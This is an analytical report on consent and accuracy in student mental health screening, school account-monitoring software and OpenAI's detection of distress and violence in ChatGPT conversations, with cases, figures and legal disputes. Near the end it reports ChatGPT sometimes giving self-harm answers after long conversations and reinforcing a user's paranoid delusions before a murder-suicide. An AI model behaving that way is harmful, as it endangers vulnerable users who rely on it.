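A screening result that a school keeps under a student's name may be an education record under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA). Under FERPA, schools must let parents see their children's education records and, with several exceptions, may not release those records without the parents' written consent (Cole, 2021).

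For years, the federal government accepted opt-out consent for many surveys. The U.S. Department of Education's *Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment (PPRA)* (2020) says that schools need prior consent for a survey on a protected subject only if it is compulsory and funded by a department programme. Otherwise, they must notify parents and let them opt out.

The department changed its position in a letter to schools on August 26, 2026. According to the education news site K-12 Dive, the department now considers all such surveys "required", even when a school presents them as optional, because students feel obliged to do what a teacher or counsellor asks. *The Federal Update* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm The Bruman Group, adds that the department applies the consent rule to every survey in a school that receives federal money, whoever pays for the survey.

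| Survey on a protected subject | 2020 guidance | August 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory, with department funding | Prior consent | Prior written consent |
| Compulsory, with other funding | Notice and opt-out | Prior written consent |
| Optional | Notice and opt-out | Prior written consent |

The letter explicitly applies this to mental health screening, and schools that do not comply risk losing federal funds (Deseret News, 2026). In October, the Justice and Education departments wrote to state attorneys general about "patterns of noncompliance" with both laws (Modan, 2026, *Trump administration threatens federal funds over mental health screenings*). By early November, Illinois faced a federal deadline to change its policies (Barker, 2026, *Trump administration demands Illinois change school mental health screening policies*).

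The department is right that children rarely refuse a teacher, but its legal argument is weaker. If every survey is compulsory and any federal money a school receives counts as funding for the survey, then almost no survey could proceed with only an opt-out. Yet the department's own 2020 guidance devotes a whole category to such surveys. A court might well conclude that Congress did not intend the opt-out to apply so rarely.

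The courts may never have to decide this dispute. Topeka's school district, in a separate FERPA dispute over gender records, denied breaking the law but signed an agreement with the department in August, partly to protect its federal funding. Illinois districts could comply for the same reason, and more easily, because state law already allows opt-in consent. America First Legal's *Illinois Mental Health Screening Law Letter* (2025), from a conservative legal group, correctly objected that the Illinois law permits screening without written consent, but a district could still collect signatures and satisfy both the state and federal governments on this point.

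State and federal rules on access to the results are harder to reconcile. Under the state's confidentiality law, students aged 12 to 17 can object to their parents seeing certain mental health records, and a therapist may refuse the parents access for compelling reasons. Under the guidance, districts should follow the stricter confidentiality rule when a record falls under both state and federal law. Federal officials, who insist that parents can see all their children's education records, could treat withholding a record on that basis as a breach of FERPA, even if the parents had signed a consent form.

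### Who goes unscreened under opt-in

A consent form can be missing because a parent objects, because the letter is still in a school bag, or because the parent doesn't read English. Schools that use opt-in consent treat all these cases as refusals, while schools that use opt-out consent treat them all as agreement, so both will often be wrong.

The state guidance says passive consent leads to "considerably higher participation rates", and warns schools that choose active consent to make sure no group is left out. The children most likely to go unscreened are probably those whose parents are hard to reach or distrust the school, and those whose distress is related to their parents. Many will also have less access to care elsewhere.

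Suppose two schools each have 1,000 students, 40 of them at high risk, and use a test with TeenScreen's accuracy. Suppose also that 90 percent of all students take part at the opt-out school, while 40 percent of high-risk students and half of the others take part at the opt-in school.

| | Opt-out | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|
| Students tested | 900 | 496 |
| High-risk students flagged | 27 | 12 |
| High-risk students missed or not tested | 13 | 28 |
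| False flags | 147 | 82 |
| PPV | 16% | 13% |

The opt-in school finds fewer than half as many high-risk students. Its flags are also slightly less reliable because high-risk students make up a smaller share of those it tests. But it wrongly flags 65 fewer students. If the school has nothing useful to offer students after a flag, lower participation does some good. The state's argument for opt-out therefore depends on the quality of follow-up.

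An opt-out protects families only if the school acts on it. In 2026 the U.S. Department of Education found that Burlington Public Schools had broken the law by ignoring parents who had opted their children out of a survey with questions about sex and gender identity.

A school could ask every parent to answer yes or no, then phone those who don't reply, instead of guessing whether they consent. If the parents then signed, this would meet the federal requirement for written consent. It would probably also bring in many children whose forms had gone missing. The calls would take staff time, but a school without enough staff to phone 300 parents would also struggle to interview 193 flagged students.

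### The child's own agreement

The dispute over parental consent can draw attention away from the child, who answers the questions. The Illinois guidance advises schools to explain the screening in age-appropriate terms and seek the student's agreement, usually called assent, before starting. It also notes that students have legal rights over their mental health information from the age of 12.

The federal letter's point about pressure applies here too. A parent's signature does not make it easier for a child to refuse a teacher, and may make it harder, since two authorities have now approved the test. A school could make assent meaningful by letting students skip any question or hand in a blank form without classmates or teachers noticing. It would also have to tell students beforehand who will read their answers. A student who learns only afterwards that a parent can see the answers has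 not really agreed, and will probably be less honest next year.

When a child is unhappy because of how a parent treats them, a school using opt-in consent needs that parent's signature before it can give the child a questionnaire. Opt-out consent only partly solves this problem, because the parent can still refuse. Supporters of the federal position would answer that parents usually know their children best and that schools shouldn't plan around the worst families. Neither system replaces a counsellor whom a child can approach without an appointment.

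### When the tool infers more than it asks

The questionnaires Illinois is considering are fixed forms, but districts may choose their own tool without the state board's approval if it meets the board's criteria. The board says it left out the youngest children partly because they would need staff to help them one at a time or in small groups. An AI agent could read questions aloud to a seven-year-old and rephrase them, so companies could sell such agents to schools for this age group. Illinois's restrictions on AI in therapy might not stop a school from using one without licensed staff.

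Parents who agree to the SDQ can read all 25 of its questions first, and PPRA gives them the right to inspect such a survey. K-12 Dive, however, describes a Kentucky mother whose district let her look at a student mental health survey but refused to give her a copy, citing copyright. Lower courts sided with the district, and the Supreme Court declined to hear her case in June 2026. Parents could hardly inspect an AI agent's interview in advance, because the agent would make up many of its questions in response to the child's earlier answers. A school could show parents the agent's instructions and some sample interviews, but these would only suggest what it might ask their child.

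The agent could also infer things it never asked about. From answers about sleep and stress at home, it might conclude that the parents drink, that they are short of money or that the child is gay. Some of these inferences would be wrong, and all of them concern subjects that PPRA protects. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FAQs* on the law advises schools to check a survey question by question for protected subjects. That works for a form, but it would miss a protected subject that appears only in the agent's conclusions. Software that monitors pupils' accounts asks no questions, so such a check would have nothing to review.

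Consent to a questionnaire should not cover an agent of this kind, because the parent agreed to a known set of questions and a known score. Illinois's rules on sharing could be a model for better consent, since they require consent forms to specify the kind of information and the purpose. A school could apply the same standard to what the agent records. The form would list the conclusions the agent may draw, such as a depression score and a warning of immediate danger, and the school would set the system to discard everything else.

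This would remove part of the reason for using an agent, which is that it can follow up an unexpected answer. It would also need an exception for serious danger, since no school could ignore a child who revealed abuse. But without such limits, the school might keep a transcript of the whole conversation, rather than the few dozen numbers a questionnaire produces. A later, more capable model could search that transcript for things that neither the parent nor the child had in mind when they agreed.

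### Uttar Pradesh's plan

These questions may soon arise in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state. On November 20, 2026, the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala reported that the state's higher education department planned to use AI to assess university students' mental health and identify what help they need. A task force of seven vice-chancellors had 15 days to submit a plan for a common platform for both screening and treatment.

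In September the Uttar Pradesh government decided to set up mental health support cells in all universities and colleges after a rise in student suicides, according to Bajpai (2026). The cells are to offer counselling in a safe and confidential setting, but that promise would not automatically extend to a platform that assesses students who have not asked for counselling.

The department announced the plan before the task force had written it, so the consent terms were probably still undecided. Most university students are adults, so the main question is whether they can refuse without consequences from an institution that also marks their exams. A single platform could get flagged students into treatment faster, but it would also make it easy to count one click as consent to the test, the storage of the result and the treatment, unless the task force offers a separate choice for each.

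## Software that monitors pupils' accounts for signs of self-harm

Students can leave a questionnaire blank, but monitoring software gives them no such choice because it reads what they have already written in their school emails, essays and chats. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reported for the Associated Press (AP) that thousands of American school districts use such software to look for signs that students might hurt themselves or others. The software is closer to surveillance than to screening because it runs continuously and reports to the school, not to the student.

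### How a flag reaches a school

*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that sell this software. Twelve monitored students around the clock, wherever they were. Ten said they used AI to raise flags, and four gave individual students a "wellness" or "risk" score.

The table shows how three of the products work, according to Gaggle's *Student Trust and Privacy Center*, GoGuardian and Lightspeed Systems' *Lightspeed Alert*.

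| | Gaggle | GoGuardian Beacon | Lightspeed Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it scans | School email, documents, chats, calendars and web activity | Activity on school devices, plus school email and documents | Web browsing, social media, email and documents |
| Who reviews a flag at the company | One reviewer, then a second if the first is concerned | Specialists, for "active planning" alerts only, if the school has enabled this service | Specialists, if the school has enabled this service |
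| What happens in an emergency | Staff phone the school, then the police after three failed attempts | Staff contact people the school has chosen | Staff phone everyone on the school's list, then the police |

All three send their alerts to school staff, who decide whether to tell parents.

Gaggle scores text using keywords and machine learning. Gaggle (2021) told US senators that its models learn from about 45 million items that its reviewers have labelled as concerning or irrelevant. The models therefore learn to predict how a reviewer would label a text, not whether the student will come to harm.

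The threshold for flagging a pupil's writing can depend on how much staff have time to read. *Using Language Models to Detect Alarming Student Responses* (2023) describes a comparable system for online school tests, which sends a fixed percentage of answers to reviewers. Its designers try to include as many true cases as possible in that percentage, even if most of what the reviewers read is harmless.

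Gaggle reports that it scanned roughly 10 billion items around the 2020–21 school year and that more than 41 million needed human review. It treated some 360,000, or about 0.0036 percent of items scanned, as incidents that an adult should know about, so reviewers dropped about 99 percent of what the software flagged. Gaggle says it asks the police to check on a student in about 0.41 percent of incidents, which would be roughly 1,500 police visits a year at that volume.

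Many schools do without human review. O'Daffer and colleagues found review teams at only six of the 14 companies they examined, though they left out Gaggle, whose website describes one. Even these teams may see little context. One reviewer wrote on Gaggle's blog that they typically get a short excerpt and very rarely have a complete picture of the student's life or mental state.

### The records from Lawrence and Polk County

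Companies rarely publish how often their alerts are wrong, but the Associated Press obtained records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, which used the monitoring software Gaggle. The district received more than 1,200 alerts in 10 months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 false alarms from homework. In one photography class, the principal's office called in students because Gaggle had flagged their pictures for nudity. The software had already deleted the photographs from the students' school accounts, but some students had copies that showed the flags were wrong.

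Gaggle's *K-12 Online Safety Management Software* nevertheless advertises "Less Than 1% False Positives". The gap may be partly due to how companies define a false positive. *Lightspeed’s response to AP’s coverage of school safety tech*, from a rival company, argues that an alert about a joke is not a false positive, because someone still needed to look at it. That definition is reasonable for judging whether the software reads text correctly, but it doesn't measure how many flagged students need help. In Lawrence, apparently little more than a third did, counting every type of concern. The records also can't show how many students in distress Gaggle missed.

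In Florida, an alert can lead to involuntary commitment under the state's Baker Act, which allows authorities to have someone examined against their will if they pose a risk to themselves or others. Officers in Polk County, a school district of more than 100,000 students, said at school board meetings that their safety programme had received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. These led to 72 involuntary hospitalisation cases under the Act, or about one for every seven alerts.

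AP does not report how many of the 72 were mistakes, and the number can't be inferred from Lawrence's error rate. Even if only a third of Polk's alerts were right, that would be about 165 students, so all 72 could have been flagged correctly. Being committed doesn't prove that a flag was right either, because students are detained before they are examined. The district would need to publish how many of these students the hospital released without finding a serious risk, and how many were already getting care.

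A correct flag can also harm a pupil if it leads to psychiatric commitment. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told AP that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic rather than helpful.

### From a joke to a jail cell

The best-documented case of a pupil's message leading to consequences involves a supposed threat to others. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl at Fairview Middle School in Tennessee was chatting with friends through her school account. They had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked what she was doing on Thursday, she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans.

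Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and her parents could not speak to her until the next day. Her mother says the girl spent the night in a cell. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

Several people could have stopped this. If Gaggle followed its usual procedure, two reviewers read the message, and the teasing just before it might have shown them that it was a joke. But a reviewer who dismisses a real threat has far more to fear than one who passes on a joke. The school could have talked to the girl and her friends, but a new state law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, so waiting to find out what she meant risked breaking the law. The police could have called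 her parents before taking her to jail.

Jeff Patterson, Gaggle's chief executive, said the school system had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the message as a "teachable moment". Nobody seems to have had a clear duty to find out whether the girl meant what she wrote. Srinivasan and colleagues found a similar weakness in teams of AI agents. The teams improved when one agent was responsible for the safety of the whole result. A school could make one person responsible for speaking to a flagged student before anyone calls the police, unless a life is in immediate danger.

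That person would also need to be willing to drop the matter. *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026) describes a student in Marana, Arizona, who was drafting an email to a teacher about a bad grade. He typed a joke about shooting up the school, read it aloud to his mother and deleted it. The school's monitoring software captured it, and the principal phoned within an hour. His mother explained that it was a joke, and he had a clean disciplinary record, but the school suspended him. The family has sued, and the case is before a state trial court.

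The equivalent safeguard for a self-harm flag would be for a counsellor to talk with the student before anyone considers involuntary commitment. A student who had quoted a song lyric could then explain that in a minute or two.

### Lives saved

Some alerts seem to have saved lives. In its letter to the senators, Gaggle describes one that reached Chris Taylor, a high school principal, on a Friday evening when the district's student information system was down. Taylor, the assistant principal and the police chief rushed to the school to find a phone number for the girl's family on paper. They reached her mother, who found her daughter about to swallow a bottle of pills. Taylor believes the girl would have died without the alert.

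Counsellors also value the alerts. One in Vancouver, Washington, told The Seattle Times and AP, in *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, that they receive three or four a month and that families often don't know their child is struggling. In about half of these cases, the district contacts parents immediately. Lawrence officials say Gaggle detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

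The companies' totals are harder to believe. Gaggle says its alerts helped save the lives of 1,408 students in 2020–21. In its own letter, it says just over 6,000 Americans aged 12 to 24 die by suicide each year. Gaggle would have had to prevent nearly a quarter of that number of deaths, although it worked in only about 1,500 school districts and many people in that age group have left school.

The figure more likely counts serious alerts. Gaggle describes the 1,408 as students who were attempting or planning suicide, and most people who attempt suicide survive, as they did in the ED-SAFE study. GoGuardian estimates that Beacon has kept 18,623 students from physical harm since March 2020. Neither total can show how many students would have come to harm without monitoring unless it is compared with figures for similar, unmonitored students.

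There is little independent evidence on how well this software works. The Future of Privacy Forum concluded that no independent research had shown that these systems can accurately identify suicidal students (Herold, 2021). In January 2025, the American Academy of Pediatrics still found too little data to judge how well they work, and O'Daffer and colleagues noted the same lack of research that July. According to K-12 Dive, the research organisation RAND called the software potentially useful, but the people RAND interviewed worried about the lack of oversight and of research on accuracy.

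A state could test the software fairly easily by choosing at random which districts start monitoring this year and which start next year, then comparing hospital visits for self-harm. Deaths would be too rare to compare, as they were with REACH VET. Gaggle typically charged less than $6 per student a year in 2021, so even a small benefit might justify the price. Staff time and the harm from false flags matter more than the price, and a trial would have to measure both.

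### LGBTQ and disabled students

There is good reason to suspect the software makes more mistakes about some students than others. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) cites research in which hate-speech detectors wrongly flagged text more often when it contained LGBTQ-related terms. A flag can also reveal a student's sexuality to school staff or parents. O'Daffer and colleagues list this among the possible harms, along with excessive discipline of disabled students and more false positives for Black students.

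None of this evidence measures how these products treat each group. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, goes further, saying the software often disproportionately targets LGBTQ and minority students. But its demonstration concerns which websites the software flags and blocks, so it provides little evidence about the accuracy of suicide alerts.

Gaggle says in its defence that its algorithm reads anonymous text and so cannot take account of race or sexual orientation. But an algorithm can treat certain words as suspicious without knowing who wrote them, and without demographic data the company cannot check whether its error rates differ between groups. School districts could check at least part of this. They already record which students have disabilities, for example, and could compare how often alerts about these students and about others turn out to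 be non-issues.

Monitoring also captures more of the lives of lower-income students, because those whose only computer comes from the school have no personal laptop on which to keep some things private.

### "Will this get Gaggled?"

Students change what they write when they know software is reading it. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, students at Lawrence High School think about their wording in emails and presentations, and ask each other, "Will this get Gaggled?" Natasha Torkzaban, a former student there, told AP that Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because the essay contained the words "mental health". The Vancouver counsellor said that students find a workaround once they know the software is flagging them.

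Nobody seems to have measured how often students stop writing about distress because of monitoring. If the most troubled students learn to avoid school accounts, the software will miss more of them, and the fall in alerts could be mistaken for an improvement in students' mental health. Researchers could compare how often students mention distress before and after a school announces monitoring, preferably alongside an anonymous survey that shows whether the distress itself has changed.

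Outsiders may also read what students write. According to Newsday, reporters from The Seattle Times and AP accidentally received almost 3,500 sensitive student documents through a records request. The documents had no password, so anyone with the link could read them.

### The Lawrence lawsuit

Nine current and former Lawrence students sued the district in August 2025. They allege that searching their files violated the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. The district denies violating their rights. Its contract with Gaggle ended that summer, and it has since switched to a similar product, ManagedMethods, without a school board vote.

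The students have won a dispute over records but not yet the main case. Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law* reports that in April 2026 Judge Kathryn Vratil ruled that the district had broken Kansas law by failing to respond properly to requests for documents about the switch. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that she later ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 in legal fees. A jury trial is due in January 2027.

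Vratil also dismissed the graduates' requests for an order against the monitoring, because the district's policies no longer apply to them. This makes such software hard to challenge, since a student who sues in their final year will probably graduate before the trial.

The district argues that it needs monitoring software to comply with laws such as the Children's Internet Protection Act. O'Daffer and colleagues point out that the Act requires web filtering, which blocks certain content, and that scanning students' communications and reporting students by name is more invasive. The district may therefore struggle to show that the Act requires this monitoring.

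### Language models in the review

In 2026 the companies expanded what they monitor. Lightspeed Systems (2026) began monitoring emojis in March. In July, GoGuardian (2026) announced that Beacon could check Google Docs on any device, including a student's own phone, and would soon show schools what students type to AI chatbots. Securly already monitors such conversations, and Education Week (2026) reports that the company flagged about 2 percent of students' exchanges with AI, more than 24,000, as potentially unsafe. One was from a student who wanted help writing an email to tell their mother about suicidal thoughts, and Securly informed the district.

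Some companies also use language models to sort or explain flags. Securly uses one to recognise homework. If such a tool had removed all of the roughly 200 homework alerts in Lawrence, the share of non-issues would have fallen only from about 65 to 58 percent. ManagedMethods, Lawrence's new supplier, uses a language model to write short explanations of its flags. These could save staff time, but they could also make a wrong flag more convincing. In Jacobs and colleagues' study, short explanations made wrong recommendations more convincing to clinicians choosing antidepressants.

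None of these companies describes an AI agent that reviews flags alone and decides whom to call. They have an obvious reason to build one, because at 30 seconds each, the 41 million items that Gaggle's staff had to review in 2020–21 would take about 340,000 hours to read. An agent could also read the whole conversation instead of an excerpt, and might have recognised the Tennessee girl's message as a joke. But it would replace the only people outside the school who look at a flag before staff or police act on it. Before using such an agent, a company could test it on old flags whose outcomes schools have recorded, and count the false alarms it removes and the students in danger it misses.

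## How OpenAI detects distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI checks ChatGPT conversations for signs of suicide, psychosis and violence, and in some cases it alerts a parent, a friend or the police. Software that monitors pupils' accounts is used only if a school chooses it, whereas ChatGPT users deal directly with the company that monitors them. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week in February 2026, about 150 times as many as the VA's suicide model covers.

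### Screening under the terms of use

OpenAI now carries out several steps of a screening programme, though it did not set out to run one. It looks for signs of a condition in people who mostly use ChatGPT for other reasons, flags those who pass some threshold and directs them towards help. Unlike in a screening programme, nobody invites users to take a test or explains it to them first, and no clinician examines the people flagged to find out which of them are ill. The checks are also continuous, as in surveillance, although the first response to a sign that someone may be suicidal goes to the user and not to an authority.

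OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated tools that flag accounts and conversations. The tools include classifiers, which sort text into categories; reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering; and lists of blocked terms. Trained staff then read the flagged material in context and look for patterns over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. If the concern is self-harm, ChatGPT responds on its own, and staff review the conversation before OpenAI alerts anyone else.

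People accept OpenAI's terms when they start using ChatGPT, and the company presents much of its monitoring as enforcement of its usage policies. Those policies forbid using ChatGPT for violence, so enforcing them is a fair basis for banning someone who plans an attack. It justifies assessing a user's state of mind less well, because feeling suicidal is not misuse of the product and few people expect a psychological assessment when they ask for help with a task such as writing a cover letter.

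Illinois advises schools to get separate permission before storing or sharing a result. The only choice about sharing that OpenAI offers adults is whether a friend or relative may receive an alert. Its descriptions of the system mention no way to turn off detection.

### How many of the flags would be wrong

The first column of figures below comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The second column is approximate because it applies those rates to the 900 million weekly users of February 2026. Some people belong in more than one row.

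| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Users in a week |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,350,000 |
| Signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,350,000 |

OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in how it measures them can greatly change its estimates. It also acknowledged that it has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of the dangerous conversations.

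The company did not publish sensitivity or specificity with these estimates, so the next table is an illustration. It assumes the system finds 80 percent of people with each sign and the estimated rates are right.

| Sign | Assumed specificity | True flags a week | False flags a week | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 99% | 1,080,000 | 8,986,500 | 11% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 99.9% | 1,080,000 | 898,650 | 55% |
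| Psychosis or mania | 99% | 504,000 | 8,993,700 | 5% |
| Psychosis or mania | 99.9% | 504,000 | 899,370 | 36% |

Both specificities are much higher than the PHQ-9's 85 percent, but even the better one would produce about 900,000 false flags a week for each sign. If errors were independent from week to week, a regular user with no suicidal plans would have about a 5 percent chance of at least one false flag for suicide in a year. In practice, most errors would probably involve the same people week after week, such as novelists, nurses and bereaved relatives who often write about suicide.

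False flags could also distort the estimates. OpenAI does not explain whether 0.15 percent is simply the share of users its system flagged or a figure it corrected for errors. If it is the raw share, the specificity must be at least about 99.85 percent, because at anything lower the false flags alone would exceed 0.15 percent of users. Suppose the specificity was 99.9 percent and the sensitivity 80 percent. The true rate would then be:

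(share flagged − false-flag rate) / (sensitivity − false-flag rate) = (0.0015 − 0.001) / (0.8 − 0.001) ≈ 0.06%

That is less than half the published estimate. But the 0.15 percent covers only explicit signs, so it leaves out people who hint at suicide or never mention it to a chatbot.

Even among users who are correctly flagged, few will die by suicide within a year. At the general population's suicide rate, roughly 90,000 of 900 million users would die by suicide each year. Even if all of them were among the 1.35 million people who showed explicit signs in a given week, they would make up less than 7 percent of that group, and the true share is certainly lower. Someone who is planning suicide needs help whether or not they would have died, but the low share of deaths is a strong reason to keep the response mild.

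### Crisis lines, parents and trusted contacts

For years, OpenAI responded to users' distress mildly and only within the conversation. According to its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to refuse to give self-harm instructions and to steer users towards help. By August 2025, ChatGPT was directing people who expressed suicidal intent to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain.

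OpenAI admitted in the same post that this did not always work. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentioned suicide and then, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented. OpenAI's classifiers also sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. By October 2025, OpenAI estimated that responses on suicide and self-harm that fell short of its standards had become 65 percent less common. OpenAI set those standards itself, and the clinicians it asked to rate responses agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

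Better responses may not lead more people to get help, and the automated messages in the DISCOVER trial did not. OpenAI could learn more by randomly varying the wording of its crisis messages and asking willing users a month later how they are and whether they contacted anyone.

OpenAI decided in 2025 not to refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* pointed out that a human therapist would have to report a patient who was a danger to themselves. The comparison is only partly fair, because a therapist has met the patient and can ask more questions before deciding. OpenAI has only the text, and if it sent the police after every flag, a large share of the visits would be to people with no plan to harm themselves. Some school alerts have already ended in involuntary commitment. OpenAI's April 2026 description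 still gave only danger to other people as grounds for notifying the police.

OpenAI began to alert people close to users who may be in distress. Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's. If OpenAI's automated system and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, the company may notify the parent by email, text message or phone notification. Parents cannot read the conversations and receive only the information they need to keep the teenager safe.

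Character.AI, another chatbot company that people have blamed for teenagers' suicides, introduced similar parental controls in March 2025, half a year before OpenAI. Such controls do nothing for families that never set them up. Axios expected that it would be hard to persuade teenagers to link their accounts, and quoted Kate O'Loughlin, who runs the children's media company SuperAwesome, as saying that platforms tend to leave the monitoring to parents. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, from August 2026, describes a version of the chatbot for anyone who gives their age as 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. Estimating age extends some protections to teenagers who have lied about theirs, but OpenAI still cannot alert a parent whose account it doesn't know about.

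In May 2026 the company offered something similar to adults. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept the invitation.
2. If the automated system later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to begin.
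3. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the conversation, with the aim of doing so in under an hour.
4. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message explaining that self-harm came up and suggesting that they check in. The message includes no quotations from the conversation.

Users consent to this more fully than to any other way OpenAI tells outsiders about them. They agree in advance, choose the contact, get a warning before the contact is told, and can remove the contact at any time. The response is also mild, so a false flag might lead to an awkward phone call but not a police visit. Even a phone call would harm some people, such as those whose trusted contact had become the source of their distress.

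By October 2026, a flag could have the following results.

| User | Signs of self-harm | Signs of violence towards others |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Crisis-line message; alert to a trusted contact, if the user has one | Ban; police referral if the danger seems credible and imminent |
| Teenager with a linked parent | Crisis-line message; possible alert to the parent | As for adults, and OpenAI tells the parent if it closes the account |
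| Teenager without a linked parent | Crisis-line message | As for adults |

### What OpenAI detected before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), OpenAI had detected and banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

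After she described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, OpenAI's automated system flagged her account and sent it to human reviewers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal, about a dozen employees discussed the messages, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. The managers decided not to because they did not think the messages showed a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", as the company's rule required.

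O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister two weeks after the shooting. O'Leary also disclosed that the shooter had used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who came back, but the company found this account only after the shooter's name became public.

The ban was therefore the only action OpenAI took, and it did not keep her off ChatGPT. Even a successful ban has a drawback, because it ends the company's contact with someone it considers dangerous and nobody else takes over.

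O'Leary also described how the rules had changed. OpenAI had asked mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts to help refine its criteria, and such experts now help assess difficult cases. Reviewers can refer someone who has not mentioned a target, weapon or time if they still think violence may be imminent. O'Leary wrote that under these rules OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it found the account today. The company also promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, get better at finding banned users who return and periodically reassess its automated thresholds.

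OpenAI changed the criteria "several months" before the letter, so it seems to have done so after banning the account but before the shooting. If staff had then applied the new criteria to accounts they had already banned, they might have found hers in time. O'Leary doesn't mention any such check, which would take much less work than monitoring more people.

It is unclear whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police would have received descriptions of violence, apparently without a plan, eight months before the attack. They might have found more if they had investigated, since she had also allegedly simulated a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox. Hindsight also makes it easier to be sure that the messages deserved a referral. The employees who read them in June had to compare them with the messages of many other people who wrote about guns and never shot anyone.

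Global News reported that the case drew criticism of OpenAI and calls for regulation. In September 2026, British Columbia sued the company in California for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province also alleges that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it promised.

### More than 200 police referrals in three months

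OpenAI announced on October 30, 2026, that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company did not break the figure down by place or outcome, and did not give a figure for any earlier quarter. As a result, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the new criteria led to more referrals, or how many of the people referred were dangerous.

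At that rate, OpenAI would make about 800 referrals a year, or fewer than one for every million weekly users, so it clearly does not report everyone who writes about violence. The low number could mean that reviewers are careful or that they miss a lot.

OpenAI also said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories as evidence. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) looked into both. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed the information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in detention and was released in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

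If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. The man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. This would be a serious omission, because a violent sentence might be a plan, an answer to the chatbot's question, or part of a story written with the chatbot, and an investigator would need both sides of the conversation to know which.

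The Brazilian case and the Tumbler Ridge case show the two errors OpenAI has to weigh. In simplified form, a referral does more good than harm on average if:

chance that the person would attack > H / (H + B)

Here H is the harm a referral does to someone harmless, and B is the harm it prevents when the person is dangerous. If people judged B to be 1,000 times as large as H, a referral would be justified when the chance of an attack was above about 0.1 percent, so nearly everyone OpenAI referred could be harmless. If the police stopped only one attack in ten, B would be a tenth as large and the minimum chance would rise to about 1 percent.

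Defenders of the looser rules can argue from this that eight deaths outweigh a great many unnecessary police visits, but the argument works only if H is small. The harm ranges from very little, for a short talk with a trained officer, to a great deal, for an innocent person detained for 54 days. OpenAI uses the same criteria for users worldwide and does not control what the police do with a referral, so whether a message leads to a conversation or to detention could depend on the user's country.

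Legal pressure mostly pushes OpenAI to report more users. British Columbia is suing the company over a referral it did not make, and a California court has combined several mental health cases about ChatGPT into one proceeding. A person OpenAI wrongly reported would find it harder to sue, and might never learn why the police came.

The October announcement also introduced an automatic response and described no human review of it. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to automatically end conversations that show someone is fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily suspend an account after several such endings. Ending a chat could stop the model from reinforcing an obsession. Axios cites a Wall Street Journal report about a man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid delusions. But ending a chat could also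 cut off someone who was trying to talk themselves out of an attack, when the chatbot might have persuaded them to seek help.

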